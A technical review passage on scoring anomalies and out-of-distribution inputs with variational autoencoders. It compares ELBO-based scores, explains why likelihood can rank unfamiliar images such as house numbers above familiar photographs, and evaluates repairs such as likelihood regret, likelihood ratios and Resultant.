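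$$\log p(x)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(x,z)-\log q(z\mid x)\big]}_{\text{ELBO}}+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\Vert\,p(z\mid x)\big).$$

The first term on the right is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. It can never exceed $\log p(x)$, and the gap is exactly the divergence from the encoder's distribution to the true posterior. Writing $p(x,z)$ as $p(x\mid z)\,p(z)$ splits the ELBO in two:

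$$\text{ELBO}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{q}[\log p(x\mid z)]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\Vert\,p(z)\big).$$

The reconstruction term is high when the decoder can reconstruct the input from the encoder's codes. The KL term penalises the encoder for moving the distribution of codes away from the prior. For a Gaussian encoder and a standard normal prior it equals $\tfrac12\sum_j(\mu_j^2+\sigma_j^2-1-\log\sigma_j^2)$, so only the reconstruction term needs random sampling. Training maximises the ELBO over the training inputs. Kingma and Welling found that one sampled code per input was enough when they processed 100 inputs at a time.

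An and Cho misprint the identity for $\log p(x)$, writing the prior $p(z)$ in place of the true posterior. If their version were right, the two KL terms would cancel and the reconstruction term would equal $\log p(x)$. This equality would strongly support the score they propose, but it is false. The two-term bound they train with is correct.

### Five scores from one model

A small model shows how the scores differ. Its code $z$ is one number with a standard normal prior. The decoder puts its mean $3z$ units from the origin along the diagonal and adds Gaussian noise of variance 1 to each of two features. Ordinary inputs then have a standard deviation of about 3.2 along the diagonal and 1 across it. The input (2, 2) is ordinary, (10, 10) is much too far along the diagonal, and (3, −3) is much too far from it. The model is simple enough for the encoder to match the true posterior exactly.

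| Score | Formula | (2, 2) | (10, 10) | (3, −3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction probability | $\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x\mid z)]$ | −2.33 | −3.29 | −11.29 |
| ELBO | reconstruction term minus KL term | −3.39 | −12.99 | −11.99 |
| Importance-weighted estimate | $\log\frac1K\sum_k \frac{p(x\mid z_k)\,p(z_k)}{q(z_k\mid x)}$ | −3.39 | −12.99 | −11.99 |
| KL term alone | $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(z\mid x)\,\Vert\,p(z))$ | 1.06 | 9.70 | 0.70 |
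| Prior density of the code | $\log p(z)$ at the encoder's mean | −1.28 | −9.92 | −0.92 |

A low value marks an unusual input, except for the KL term, where a high value does. The reconstruction probability drops only slightly at (10, 10), and a threshold strict enough to catch that input would also flag about one ordinary input in six. The KL term and the prior density have the opposite weakness. They score (3, −3) as more normal than (2, 2), because the encoder gives (3, −3) the same code as the origin. Šmídl, Bím and Pevný (2019), in *Anomaly scores for generative models*, found that the prior density has this fault on data along a parabola. They proposed multiplying the density of the residual by the density of the code, corrected for how much the decoder stretches the space around the code.

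The ELBO and the importance-weighted estimate both detect the two outliers here, and they agree because the encoder is exact. With a real encoder, the ELBO is below $\log p(x)$ by an unknown amount that varies between inputs. *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato, 2019) presents the importance-weighted estimate as the way to estimate the likelihood itself. This method draws $K$ codes from the encoder and corrects for not drawing them from the prior. With $K=1$ it is the usual one-sample estimate of the ELBO, and it approaches $\log p(x)$ as $K$ grows, though each extra code needs another pass through the decoder. It also works badly in high-dimensional latent spaces, according to *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*. Even an exact likelihood can rank unfamiliar images as more normal than familiar ones.

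All five scores are in use, but descriptions of them are not reliable. Denouden and colleagues write that An and Cho's method uses the probability of the latent embedding under a prior, but that is the score in the last row of the table. An and Cho state that their score is the reconstruction term, so the prior affects it only through training. *adVAE* (2019) describes the codes for this score as drawn from the prior, but An and Cho draw them from the encoder. Codes drawn from the prior would have no connection with the input under test.

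An and Cho's own paper is also inconsistent. The text defines the score as an average of $\log p(x\mid z)$, but the algorithm averages $p(x\mid z)$. If two sampled codes give the input probabilities of 0.1 and 0.001, averaging the probabilities gives about 0.05, while averaging the logarithms gives the equivalent of 0.01. A single code that gives the input a high probability therefore raises the score much more in the algorithm than in the text. Vasilev, Golkov and colleagues (2018) use the logarithmic version in *q-Space Novelty Detection with Variational Autoencoders* and identify it with An and Cho's score.

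### How much the KL term contributes

Vasilev and colleagues compared several of these scores on brain scans. Each input was a voxel, a small block of tissue with 46 measurements. They trained on scans of healthy volunteers and tried to pick out the lesions of three multiple sclerosis patients. With a code of 16 numbers, the KL term alone reached AUROCs of 0.803, 0.773 and 0.812 on the three scans, against 0.850, 0.860 and 0.865 for the reconstruction probability. The ELBO, which combines the two, scored 0.895, 0.856 and 0.852. Adding the KL term thus helped clearly on one scan and did slight harm on the others. (Vasilev and colleagues chose their network designs by AUROC, which takes lesion labels, so all these figures are somewhat flattering.)

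On held-out MNIST digits, the KL term alone averaged 0.457, a little worse than guessing. Nothing in training keeps the codes of other digits away from the prior, which helps explain the low score.

Some detectors nevertheless rely on the KL term. *Anomaly Detection for imbalanced datasets with Deep Generative Models* (2018) scores inputs with the full ELBO, which includes the KL term and is estimated from 100 codes per input. *Are generative deep models for novelty detection truly better?* (2018) scores by reconstruction error but gives the prior density of the code as an alternative. *Interpreting Rate-Distortion of Variational Autoencoder and Using Model Uncertainty for Anomaly Detection* (Park, Adosoglou and Pardalos, 2020) drops the decoder and trains an encoder to minimise the KL term. An encoder that returned the standard normal distribution for every input would minimise this term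 perfectly, but it would also give every anomaly a score of zero. The method can work only if the encoder fails to do this for unfamiliar inputs. Park and colleagues also randomly disable units at test time, which raises the score where the encoder's output is unstable.

*Multi-Mode Quantum Annealing for Generative Representation Learning with Boltzmann Priors* (2026) splits the KL term into two parts and tests each as a separate score. One part measures how poorly the code fits the prior, and the other measures how widely the encoder's distribution spreads. Separating them may be sensible because they enter the KL term with opposite signs, so an input that is unusual in both respects can still have an ordinary total.

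### Squared error is a Gaussian likelihood

Suppose the decoder outputs a reconstruction $\hat x$ and the noise is Gaussian with the same fixed variance $\sigma^2$ for each of the $D$ features. Then

$$-\log p(x\mid z)=\frac{\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}+\frac{D}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2).$$

The last term is the same for every input, so it doesn't affect the ranking. If the encoder's mean is the only code, An and Cho's score ranks inputs exactly as plain reconstruction error does. If the codes are sampled, the score ranks inputs by their average squared error.

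The score differs more when the decoder learns a separate variance for each feature. Suppose a machine's sensors measure a regulated voltage, normally within about 0.1 volts of its reconstruction, and a temperature, normally within about 2 degrees of its reconstruction. In reading A, the voltage is off by 0.5 volts and the temperature matches its reconstruction exactly. In reading B, the voltage matches and the temperature is off by 2 degrees.

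| | Squared error | Squared error divided by twice the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Reading A | $0.5^2 = 0.25$ | $0.25/(2\times 0.01) = 12.5$ |
| Reading B | $2^2 = 4$ | $4/(2\times 4) = 0.5$ |

Plain error makes B sixteen times as unusual as A. The learned variances correctly reverse the order, because A is five standard deviations out and B is only one. Rescaling the features before training would have part of the same effect, but it uses each feature's overall spread instead of the spread that remains after reconstruction.

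A learned variance can also hide an outlier. The decoder usually computes the variances from the code, and training doesn't control its output for codes that no normal input produces. If the decoder gave a standard deviation of 2 volts for reading A, the voltage's contribution to the negative log-probability would fall from 11.1 to 1.6, and A would look ordinary.

Learning a separate variance for each pixel can also cause problems. A pixel that is black in every training image has almost no reconstruction error, so the likelihood keeps rising as that pixel's variance shrinks towards zero. A speck of dust on the pixel can then affect the score more than the rest of the image does. Rybkin, Daniilidis and Levine (2020), in *Simple and Effective VAE Training with Calibrated Decoders*, found separate variances numerically unstable and worse than one variance shared by all pixels. The best shared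 variance is the mean squared error on the training data. However, they evaluated likelihoods and generated images, not anomaly detection, and a shared variance loses the advantage shown in the machine example.

Even a fixed variance affects training, because it sets the weight of the reconstruction term against the KL term. Many people set this balance by multiplying the KL term by a constant $\beta$, which Rybkin and colleagues show is equivalent to choosing the variance. *Latent Cluster Separation as a Regularizer for Lifelong Anomaly Detection* (2026) adds the summed squared error to the KL term without weights. By the formula above, that means a variance of one half, or a standard deviation of 0.71, for outputs that can only lie between 0 and 1. The paper then scores inputs by mean squared error alone.

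Rybkin and colleagues warn that common implementations average the squared error over the features, although the ELBO requires a sum. For an image of 784 pixels with values between 0 and 1, averaging the error but summing the KL term implies a decoder standard deviation of about 20.

### An and Cho's experiments

An and Cho tested their score on MNIST by treating each digit in turn as the anomaly. They trained on 80% of the images of the other nine digits, then tested on the remaining 20% and all images of the held-out digit. The table gives their AUROCs for the VAE, an autoencoder and linear PCA. The last column shows the KL-only results of Vasilev and colleagues, who split the data the same way but used a different network.

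| Held-out digit | VAE, reconstruction probability | Autoencoder, error | PCA, error | VAE, KL term alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.917 | 0.825 | 0.785 | 0.395 |
| 1 | 0.136 | 0.135 | 0.205 | 0.146 |
| 2 | 0.921 | 0.874 | 0.798 | 0.637 |
| 3 | 0.781 | 0.761 | 0.632 | 0.498 |
| 4 | 0.808 | 0.727 | 0.682 | 0.459 |
| 5 | 0.862 | 0.792 | 0.627 | 0.144 |
| 6 | 0.848 | 0.812 | 0.733 | 0.358 |
| 7 | 0.596 | 0.508 | 0.512 | 0.626 |
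| 8 | 0.895 | 0.869 | 0.493 | 0.792 |
| 9 | 0.545 | 0.548 | 0.410 | 0.512 |

The VAE beat the autoencoder on nine of the ten digits, by 0.046 on average over all ten. On the digit 1 the lead was 0.001, and both did far worse than chance. An and Cho attribute this to the network learning the stroke of a 1 from digits such as 4, 7 and 9. The reconstruction probability therefore shares the main weakness of reconstruction error.

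It is unclear whether the score caused the gain, because An and Cho also trained the two networks differently. Both had layers of 400 and 200 units, but they trained the autoencoder one layer at a time to remove noise from its inputs, and trained the VAE with a KL term and sampled codes. Applying plain reconstruction error to the same VAE would isolate the effect of the score, but they report no such test.

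On three brain scans, Vasilev and colleagues got AUROCs of 0.857, 0.841 and 0.882 from a VAE's plain reconstruction error and 0.850, 0.860 and 0.865 from the reconstruction probability, so neither score was consistently better. The comparison isn't exact, because the code had 24 numbers for the reconstruction error and 16 for the reconstruction probability. Using the encoder's mean instead of sampled codes changed the reconstruction probability's AUROC by 0.007 on one scan and not at all on the other two.

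An and Cho's other dataset was KDD Cup 1999, which contains nearly five million network connections and four types of attack. Trained only on normal traffic, the VAE scored 0.795 on denial-of-service attacks and the autoencoder scored 0.727. Their scores on the other three types were within 0.004 of each other. On the rarest type, in which a user gains administrator rights, the VAE's AUROC was 0.782. But with only 520 examples of this attack, the area under its precision–recall curve was 0.084, so most of its alarms would be false at most thresholds.

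An and Cho also trained on everything except the attack type under test, so the other attacks were treated as normal data. The VAE's AUROC for the rarest type rose to 0.921, against 0.806 for the autoencoder. On denial of service it fell to 0.744, below the 0.785 of PCA. An and Cho omit this exception from their summary of the results. Denial-of-service attacks make up nearly 80% of the dataset, so holding them out removed most of the training data.

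### Whether one threshold suits all data

An and Cho also argue that probabilities make thresholds objective, because "a 1% probability is always a 1% for any data". With a Gaussian decoder, however, the score is a density, a probability per unit of measurement, which can exceed 1. In the machine example, a voltage exactly equal to its reconstruction has a density of 3.99 per volt. Recording the same voltage in millivolts gives a density of 0.00399 per millivolt, so a threshold of 0.01 accepts this reading in volts but flags it in millivolts.

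A change of units multiplies all densities by the same factor and so preserves their ranking, but other changes of variable can alter it. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides $x$ between 0 and 1, and the density of $x$ is $2x$. A side of 0.9 has density 1.8 and a side of 0.3 has density 0.6, so the small cube looks more unusual. If the factory records volumes instead, the density becomes $2x/(3x^2)=2/(3x)$. The large cube now has density 0.74 and the small one 2.22, so the ranking is reversed although the cubes are the same. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, prove that a suitable invertible change can give the data almost any density ranking, or make all densities equal. Their proof assumes a perfect model, so improving the model would not solve the problem.

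Discrete data have real probabilities, but they depend heavily on the size of the input. The VAE that Xiao and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 needed on average 4.12 bits for each of the 3,072 numbers in a test photograph. That is a probability of about $10^{-3810}$ for an ordinary photograph, so rejecting inputs with a probability below 1% would reject every ordinary photograph.

The threshold is usually set by the share of ordinary inputs it flags, as *Out-of-Distribution Radar Detection with Complex VAEs* (2026) describes for radar. A threshold set this way has the same meaning across datasets, but the procedure works equally well for reconstruction error, although *OOD-RL-Bench* cautions against treating that error as a calibrated probability of abnormality. An and Cho's related point about mixed features is sounder, since learned variances remove the need to weight volts against degrees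 by hand. In their own experiments, they chose the threshold on validation data instead of using a fixed probability.

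## Why a variational autoencoder can give unfamiliar inputs high likelihood

Detecting OOD inputs by their likelihood assumes that the model gives them low density, which training does not guarantee. Training raises the model's density $p(x)$ at the training data, and because a density must integrate to one, it has to fall elsewhere. This limits the total probability outside the training data, but the density can still be very high in a region small enough to hold almost no probability, and unfamiliar inputs may lie in such a region.

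### House numbers more likely than photographs

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that unfamiliar inputs can receive high likelihood on standard image datasets. Their main model was Glow, a normalising flow, which computes an exact density by passing the input through invertible layers. They report likelihoods in bits per dimension, the negative base-2 log-likelihood divided by the number of pixel values, so lower figures mean more likely images.

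Glow trained on CIFAR-10 photographs assigned an average of 3.46 bits per dimension to new photographs and 2.39 to SVHN house numbers. Fewer bits mean higher likelihood, so over the 3,072 values in an image, the average log-likelihood of a house number was about 3,300 bits higher than that of a photograph. Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST assigned 2.96 bits per dimension to clothing and 1.83 to MNIST digits. Constant images had the highest likelihood of all, at 0.59 bits per dimension under the CIFAR-10 model.

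Glow trained on photographs gave house numbers the higher likelihood, but training it on house numbers did not produce the opposite error. Averaging the likelihoods of five Glow models made almost no difference. Stopping training early would not have helped either, because house numbers had the higher likelihood throughout. A VAE showed the same failure, as did PixelCNN, a model that predicts each pixel from earlier ones.

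Xiao and colleagues measured how badly this affects detection with a VAE. The likelihood from a VAE trained on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 0.193 against house numbers, 0.258 against constant images and 0.008 against MNIST digits. Reversing the score would raise the AUROC against MNIST to 0.992, but it would also lower the AUROC against random noise from 1 to 0.

These results all come from image data. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) treats the problem as rare in tabular data.

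### A Gaussian example in 3,072 dimensions

The reversal does not require a neural network, or even a badly fitted model. Let the training data follow a standard normal distribution with $D = 3072$ independent features, and let the model be exactly that distribution. Its log-density is

$$\log p(x) = -\frac{D}{2}\log(2\pi) - \frac{\lVert x\rVert^2}{2}.$$

The OOD inputs have the same mean of zero, but each feature has variance 0.25 instead of 1. The average of $\lVert x\rVert^2$ is $D$ for ordinary inputs and $0.25D$ for the OOD ones, so the OOD inputs gain on average

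$$\frac{D - 0.25D}{2} = 1152 \text{ nats}$$

of log-likelihood (a nat is the natural-logarithm counterpart of a bit). The log-likelihood has a standard deviation of only 39 nats among ordinary inputs and 10 among the OOD ones. Practically every OOD input therefore looks more normal than every ordinary one, and the AUROC is almost exactly zero.

Detection works when the roles are swapped. A model fitted to the narrow data scores the wide data 4,608 nats below the narrow data on average. Detection on images also fails in only one direction. Nalisnick and colleagues found that SVHN has roughly the same mean pixel values as CIFAR-10 but a variance 11% to 21% smaller, depending on the colour channel, so that SVHN, in their words, "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. They also found that making images greyer, which reduces their variance, raised their likelihood.

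Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, explain the reversal by splitting the average log-likelihood of data from any distribution $Q$ into two terms:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}[\log p(x)] = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\Vert\,p) - H(Q).$$

The KL term measures how far $Q$ is from the model, which is what a detector ought to respond to. The entropy $H(Q)$ measures how spread out $Q$ is, regardless of the model. For the Gaussian example, in nats:

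| | Ordinary inputs | OOD inputs |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the model | 0 | 977 |
| Entropy | 4,359 | 2,230 |
| Average log-likelihood | −4,359 | −3,207 |

The OOD inputs' average log-likelihood falls by 977 nats because they are different and rises by 2,129 because they are less varied. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem also show when OOD inputs with higher likelihood on average will have higher likelihood in nearly every pairing with an in-distribution input. If the average log-likelihood gap is $\mu$ and the gap between a random OOD input and a random in-distribution input has variance $\sigma^2$, the OOD input has the higher likelihood with probability at least $1 - \sigma^2/\mu^2$. Here that probability is more than 99.8%.

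### Typical sets

The density in the example is highest at the origin, but the model almost never produces a sample there because the volume near the origin is so small. Its samples lie about 55 units away, give or take 0.7, in a region called the typical set. The OOD inputs lie outside this set, about 28 units from the origin, and so are closer to the peak than the samples are. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review, explains the failure this way and adds that it can occur when the unfamiliar inputs are closer to the peak in directions of low variance, which dominate the likelihood.

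This suggests flagging inputs whose log-likelihood is either unusually high or unusually low. Such a test easily catches the OOD inputs above, which lie 29 standard deviations from the ordinary average. Nalisnick and others proposed a test of this kind in 2019. It works best on a batch of inputs that are either all ordinary or all OOD, but a deployed detector usually has to classify inputs one at a time.

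An unfamiliar input can also have an ordinary likelihood, as Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem point out. Suppose that in unfamiliar inputs, half of the 3,072 features have variance 0.5 and the other half 1.5. Their average log-likelihood then equals that of ordinary inputs, and the two-sided test has an AUROC of about 0.54, although comparing the variances of the two halves would easily separate unfamiliar inputs from ordinary ones.

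### Low entropy

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem argue that photographs have more entropy than house numbers, and clothing more than digits, so even a perfect model could give the wrong dataset in each pair the higher likelihood. The high likelihood of constant images fits this account. They did not measure the entropies, which are hard to estimate in so many dimensions.

Kim and Yoon (2026) tested the idea by raising the entropy of the OOD data in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*. They added Gaussian noise to images of house numbers and scored them with Glow trained on CIFAR-10 or on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces. AUROC rose with the noise and was close to 1 once the noise had a standard deviation above about 0.01. But noise also makes the house numbers less like the training data, so it may have raised the KL term as well.

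The split is an identity, so it holds whatever causes a failure. Low entropy produces a reversal only if the KL term is too small to outweigh it, and a model that gave house numbers almost no density would have a huge KL term. The remaining explanations are mostly about why the model gives them more density than that.

### Shared low-level features

Havtorn, Frellsen and colleagues attribute the high likelihood to features that most images share, such as edges (*Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know*, 2021). They used hierarchical VAEs, which have several layers of latent codes. The lowest layer holds most of the detail needed to rebuild the image, and the highest holds more information about what the image shows.

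When a variational autoencoder trained on clothing and another trained on digits received the same images, their encoders' features correlated strongly in the early layers and less in the later ones. Much of what a network learns from clothing therefore also serves for digits. The model trained on clothing reconstructed digits well from its lowest layer of codes, but when it had to regenerate the lower codes from the higher ones, the reconstructions looked more like clothing. A model trained on faces similarly lost unusual details, replacing sunglasses first with ordinary glasses and then with no glasses.

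Low-level features dominate the likelihood partly because there are more of them. The KL term of the ELBO is a sum over the latent dimensions of every layer, and the lower layers are usually much wider, so the few dimensions that describe the content hardly affect the total. This also explains why a model trained on varied photographs can give high likelihood to images of house numbers, but not the reverse. The features it learns from photographs also cover house numbers, while a model trained on house numbers learns too few features to cover photographs.

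The Glow figures from 2018 support this. House numbers took 2.39 bits per dimension under the model trained on photographs and 2.06 under one trained on house numbers. Training on the wrong dataset added 0.33 bits per dimension, less than a third of the 1.07 by which photographs exceeded house numbers.

### Bias in the decoder

The decoder's probability distribution can favour some images even when it reconstructs all of them perfectly. A Bernoulli decoder, a common choice for grey images, scores a pixel of brightness $x$ between 0 and 1 as

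$$x\log\lambda + (1-x)\log(1-\lambda),$$

where $\lambda$ is the decoder's output. The best output is $\lambda = x$. A black pixel then scores 0, but a mid-grey one scores $\log 0.5 = -0.69$. A perfectly reconstructed image of 784 mid-grey pixels therefore scores 543 nats below an all-black one.

In *Robust outlier detection by de-biasing VAE likelihoods* (2022), Chauhan, Mohan U and colleagues studied this mainly with the continuous Bernoulli, a version of the Bernoulli distribution corrected for brightness values between 0 and 1. They found the same U-shaped pattern, with both black images and white images scoring higher than grey ones. In a VAE trained on Fashion-MNIST, the clothing images with the highest likelihood had large black areas, as MNIST digits do.

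A categorical decoder has no such bias in theory, but Chauhan and colleagues found one in practice. The trained decoder concentrated its probability on the correct value for nearly black or nearly white pixels and spread it over neighbouring values for grey ones.

*Negative Sampling in Variational Autoencoders* (Csiszárik, Benkő and Varga, 2019) tested how changing the decoder affects the ranking of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. A Gaussian decoder gives a perfect reconstruction the same score at every brightness. For a VAE trained on clothing and tested on digits, the AUROC was 0.46 with a Bernoulli decoder and 0.98 with a Gaussian one. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, however, it fell from 0.59 with a Bernoulli decoder to 0.25 with a Gaussian one. Decoder bias may account for much of the failure on grey images, but it cannot be the whole cause on colour photographs.

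### Errors in the fitted model

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, argue that a perfect model would not make these mistakes. The process that produced CIFAR-10 would presumably never yield a house number. If so, the true density at house numbers is zero, and any model that gives them a high density is wrong there. The changes of variable that Le Lan and Dinh use to rearrange densities do not affect this argument, because a density of zero stays zero.

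A very small error in a model's probabilities can reverse the ranking. Zhang and colleagues consider a million equally probable familiar images and 10,000 unfamiliar ones with a true probability of zero. If a model moves slightly more than 1% of the probability from the familiar images to the unfamiliar ones, in equal shares, every unfamiliar image becomes more probable than every familiar one. Yet the average log-likelihood of familiar images falls by only about 0.01 nats, and the model still generates familiar images almost 99% of the time. With only 100 unfamiliar images, a loss of about 0.0001 nats would be enough. Such an error would not be noticeable in the model's samples or test likelihood.

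This criticism does not apply to the Gaussian example, but only because its two distributions overlap everywhere. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept that it applies to images. If the distributions of in-distribution and OOD images do not overlap and the model is perfect, the KL term is infinite and the average log-likelihood of the OOD images is minus infinity. Nobody observes this, so they concede that poor fit may be part of the problem.

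Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can test whether the distributions overlap. Training on OOD images gives better evidence of model error. Kirichenko and others used it to lower the density of such images in normalising flows, and Zhang and colleagues did the same in PixelCNN++, a version of PixelCNN, while the likelihood of in-distribution images stayed high. These architectures can therefore rank the OOD images used in training correctly, but ordinary maximum-likelihood training does not produce this ranking.

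The shared-feature and low-entropy explanations are largely compatible. Shared features may explain where a model mistakenly puts density, and low entropy explains why a modest amount of density there can rank unfamiliar inputs above familiar ones. The explanations imply different remedies, since a model error requires better training while an entropy effect requires a different score. Most repairs for VAEs change the score.

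### Likelihood regret

Xiao and colleagues proposed likelihood regret, a score that measures how much an input's estimated log-likelihood increases when the code is fitted to that input individually. The method first estimates the log-likelihood with the trained encoder. It then holds the decoder fixed and adjusts the encoder by gradient steps to maximise the ELBO of that one input. A large increase marks an outlier. A variant adjusts only the mean and standard deviation of the code.

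Because the decoder is fixed, the true $\log p(x)$ is the same before and after the adjustment. With the ELBO as the estimate, the identity from the previous section gives

$$\text{regret}(x) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_{\text{before}}\,\Vert\,p(z\mid x)\big) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_{\text{after}}\,\Vert\,p(z\mid x)\big).$$

The likelihood cancels, leaving only the encoder's inaccuracy on this input. The score works if the encoder is less accurate on unfamiliar inputs. With a perfect encoder, as in the small model of the previous section, the regret would be zero for every input, including the obvious outliers. Xiao and colleagues use the importance-weighted estimate instead of the ELBO in their experiments, so sampling enough codes would also bring the regret to zero.

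The table gives their AUROCs for VAEs trained on CIFAR-10. LSUN is a large collection of photographs, mostly of scenes. The scores in the last two columns compare the VAE's likelihood with that of a reference model.

| OOD data | Likelihood | Likelihood regret | Complexity correction (PNG) | Background ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.008 | 0.998 | 0.994 | 0.792 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.074 | 0.991 | 0.992 | 0.807 |
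| SVHN | 0.193 | 0.875 | 0.912 | 0.265 |
| LSUN | 0.494 | 0.691 | 0.624 | 0.632 |
| CelebA | 0.465 | 0.714 | 0.641 | 0.447 |
| Random noise | 1 | 0.994 | 0.032 | 1 |
| Constant images | 0.258 | 0.974 | 1 | 0.470 |

Likelihood regret is the only score in the table that never falls below chance, but it is weak on LSUN and CelebA. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the two datasets' textures, which are much like those of CIFAR-10. When the method adjusted only the VAE's decoder, its AUROC was 0.212 on house numbers and 0 on noise, because an adjustable decoder can fit any single image, and the narrow code no longer limits the gain in likelihood.

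### Likelihood ratios

Another way to remove the entropy term is to divide the likelihood by that of a reference model $r$. Averaged over data from $Q$, the log-ratio is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\left[\log\frac{p(x)}{r(x)}\right] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\Vert\,r) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\Vert\,p).$$

$H(Q)$ cancels in the ratio, which is low for data that the reference fits better than the main model does. How well the ratio detects unfamiliar inputs therefore depends on the choice of reference.

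Ren and others trained the reference model on randomly altered copies of the training images so that it would capture mainly the background. With CIFAR-10 as the training data and SVHN as the unfamiliar data, the method reached an AUROC of 0.930 with PixelCNN but 0.265 with a VAE. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the VAE does worse because the method needs a precise model of each pixel, and a VAE's bottleneck smooths the background.

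Serrà and others used a compression program as the reference. Their score subtracts the image's compressed length from its negative log-likelihood, both in bits, so a simple image no longer gets credit for being simple. With a VAE and PNG compression, the AUROC on house numbers rose to 0.912, but on noise it was 0.032. Noise hardly compresses, so the correction subtracts a large amount from its score. Glow rates noise 5.33 bits per dimension less likely than photographs, which leaves room for that correction, but the VAE's gap is only 1.86. (The VAE's average for noise, 5.98 bits, looks too low. By the entropy split it cannot be less than the entropy of the noise, which is 8 bits per dimension if all 256 levels are equally likely. The noise may have covered a narrower range.)

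Havtorn and colleagues need no second model, because they compare two bounds from one hierarchical VAE. The ordinary ELBO takes every code from the encoder. The other bound, $\mathcal{L}^{>k}$, takes only the codes above layer $k$ from the encoder, and draws the $k$ lowest from the model's own prediction given those above. The score is

$$LLR^{>k}(x) = \text{ELBO}(x) - \mathcal{L}^{>k}(x).$$

When the model regenerates a familiar image's details from its content, the lower bound on $\log p(x)$ falls relatively little. The bound falls a lot for a digit under a model trained on clothing, because the regenerated details belong to clothing. As with likelihood regret, $\log p(x)$ cancels from the difference between the two bounds.

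With clothing as training data and digits as OOD, the ELBO alone gave an AUROC of 0.268. The new score gave 0.964, or 0.984 when the ELBO was estimated with 250 samples per input. With CIFAR-10 as training data and SVHN as OOD, the score's AUROC was 0.811 with four layers of codes and 0.891 with a more powerful ten-layer model. These figures are somewhat optimistic because Havtorn and colleagues report the $k$ that worked best on each OOD dataset. They suggest that a deployed detector compute the score at every $k$ and flag an input if any value is far from those of ordinary data. They also expect the method to fail when the unfamiliar inputs differ only in low-level detail.

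### Removing the bias, or training against outliers

Chauhan and colleagues correct for the decoder's bias by subtracting the log-likelihood that a perfect reconstruction would get from each test image's actual log-likelihood. For a categorical decoder, they instead estimate the bias at each brightness level from the training images. They also stretch the contrast of every image, setting the darkest 5% of its values to 0 and the brightest 5% to 1, and spreading the rest evenly between.

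On a VAE trained on celebrity faces, these two steps raised the AUROCs against other photographic datasets from 0.47–0.79 to 0.85–0.88. High accuracy on most of the colour datasets required the contrast step. Results on CIFAR-10, where the subject's position varies, stayed relatively poor. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that VAE likelihoods suit images whose subject always appears in the same position, such as faces or medical scans, because the decoder has to reproduce the image pixel by pixel.

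Csiszárik and colleagues instead train the encoder to map negative examples to a region away from the prior. With a Gaussian decoder, using other photographs as negatives raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.25 to 0.93. Using images generated by the VAE itself, which requires no outside data, raised it to 0.84. But that version made some good detectors worse. For a VAE trained on house numbers and tested on photographs, the AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.75.

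### Whether a repair always beats plain likelihood

A repair may make detection worse on dataset pairs where likelihood already works, and testing it only on pairs where likelihood fails would miss this. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Resultant*, therefore ran the methods on both difficult and easier pairs, many of the easier ones being difficult pairs with the roles swapped. The table gives some of their AUROCs, with the training data before the arrow and the OOD data after it. CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

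| Score | CIFAR-10 → SVHN | CIFAR-100 → SVHN | CelebA → CIFAR-10 | SVHN → CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 → CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.249 | 0.077 | 0.278 | 0.999 | 0.572 |
| Hierarchical ratio | 0.891 | 0.523 | 0.401 | 0.642 | 0.671 |
| Likelihood regret | 0.855 | 0.349 | 0.705 | 0.948 | 0.616 |
| Complexity correction (PNG) | 0.757 | 0.732 | 0.759 | 0.993 | 0.507 |
| Background ratio | 0.298 | 0.246 | 0.678 | 0.979 | 0.703 |
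| Resultant | 0.945 | 0.883 | 0.756 | 0.999 | 0.712 |

None of the four older repairs separates house numbers from photographs as well as likelihood does, and the hierarchical ratio's AUROC is more than a third lower than likelihood's. Likelihood regret's AUROC falls to 0.349 when the training photographs come from CIFAR-100 instead of CIFAR-10, so it can fail, contrary to what Xiao and colleagues concluded from their own tests.

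Li and colleagues propose a score, Resultant, that corrects both terms of the ELBO. After training, it replaces the standard normal prior in the KL term with a distribution fitted to the codes of the training data. It then adds a bonus for images whose complexity is typical of the training data, and a smaller one for simpler or more complex images. Resultant equalled or beat likelihood on all ten pairs and on further datasets with CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 as training data.

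Resultant is still not a reliable detector. With CIFAR-10 as training data, it scored 0.530 on traffic signs and 0.630 on SUN, another photographic dataset. Its theoretical guarantee is also weaker than it looks, because Li and colleagues define improvement as a larger gap between the average scores of ordinary and OOD data, and doubling any score doubles that gap without changing the ranking. Their argument also requires ordinary images to get a larger complexity bonus than OOD images on average, which fails if the OOD images have exactly the complexity that the bonus favours. They state that the root cause of the reversal remains unresolved.

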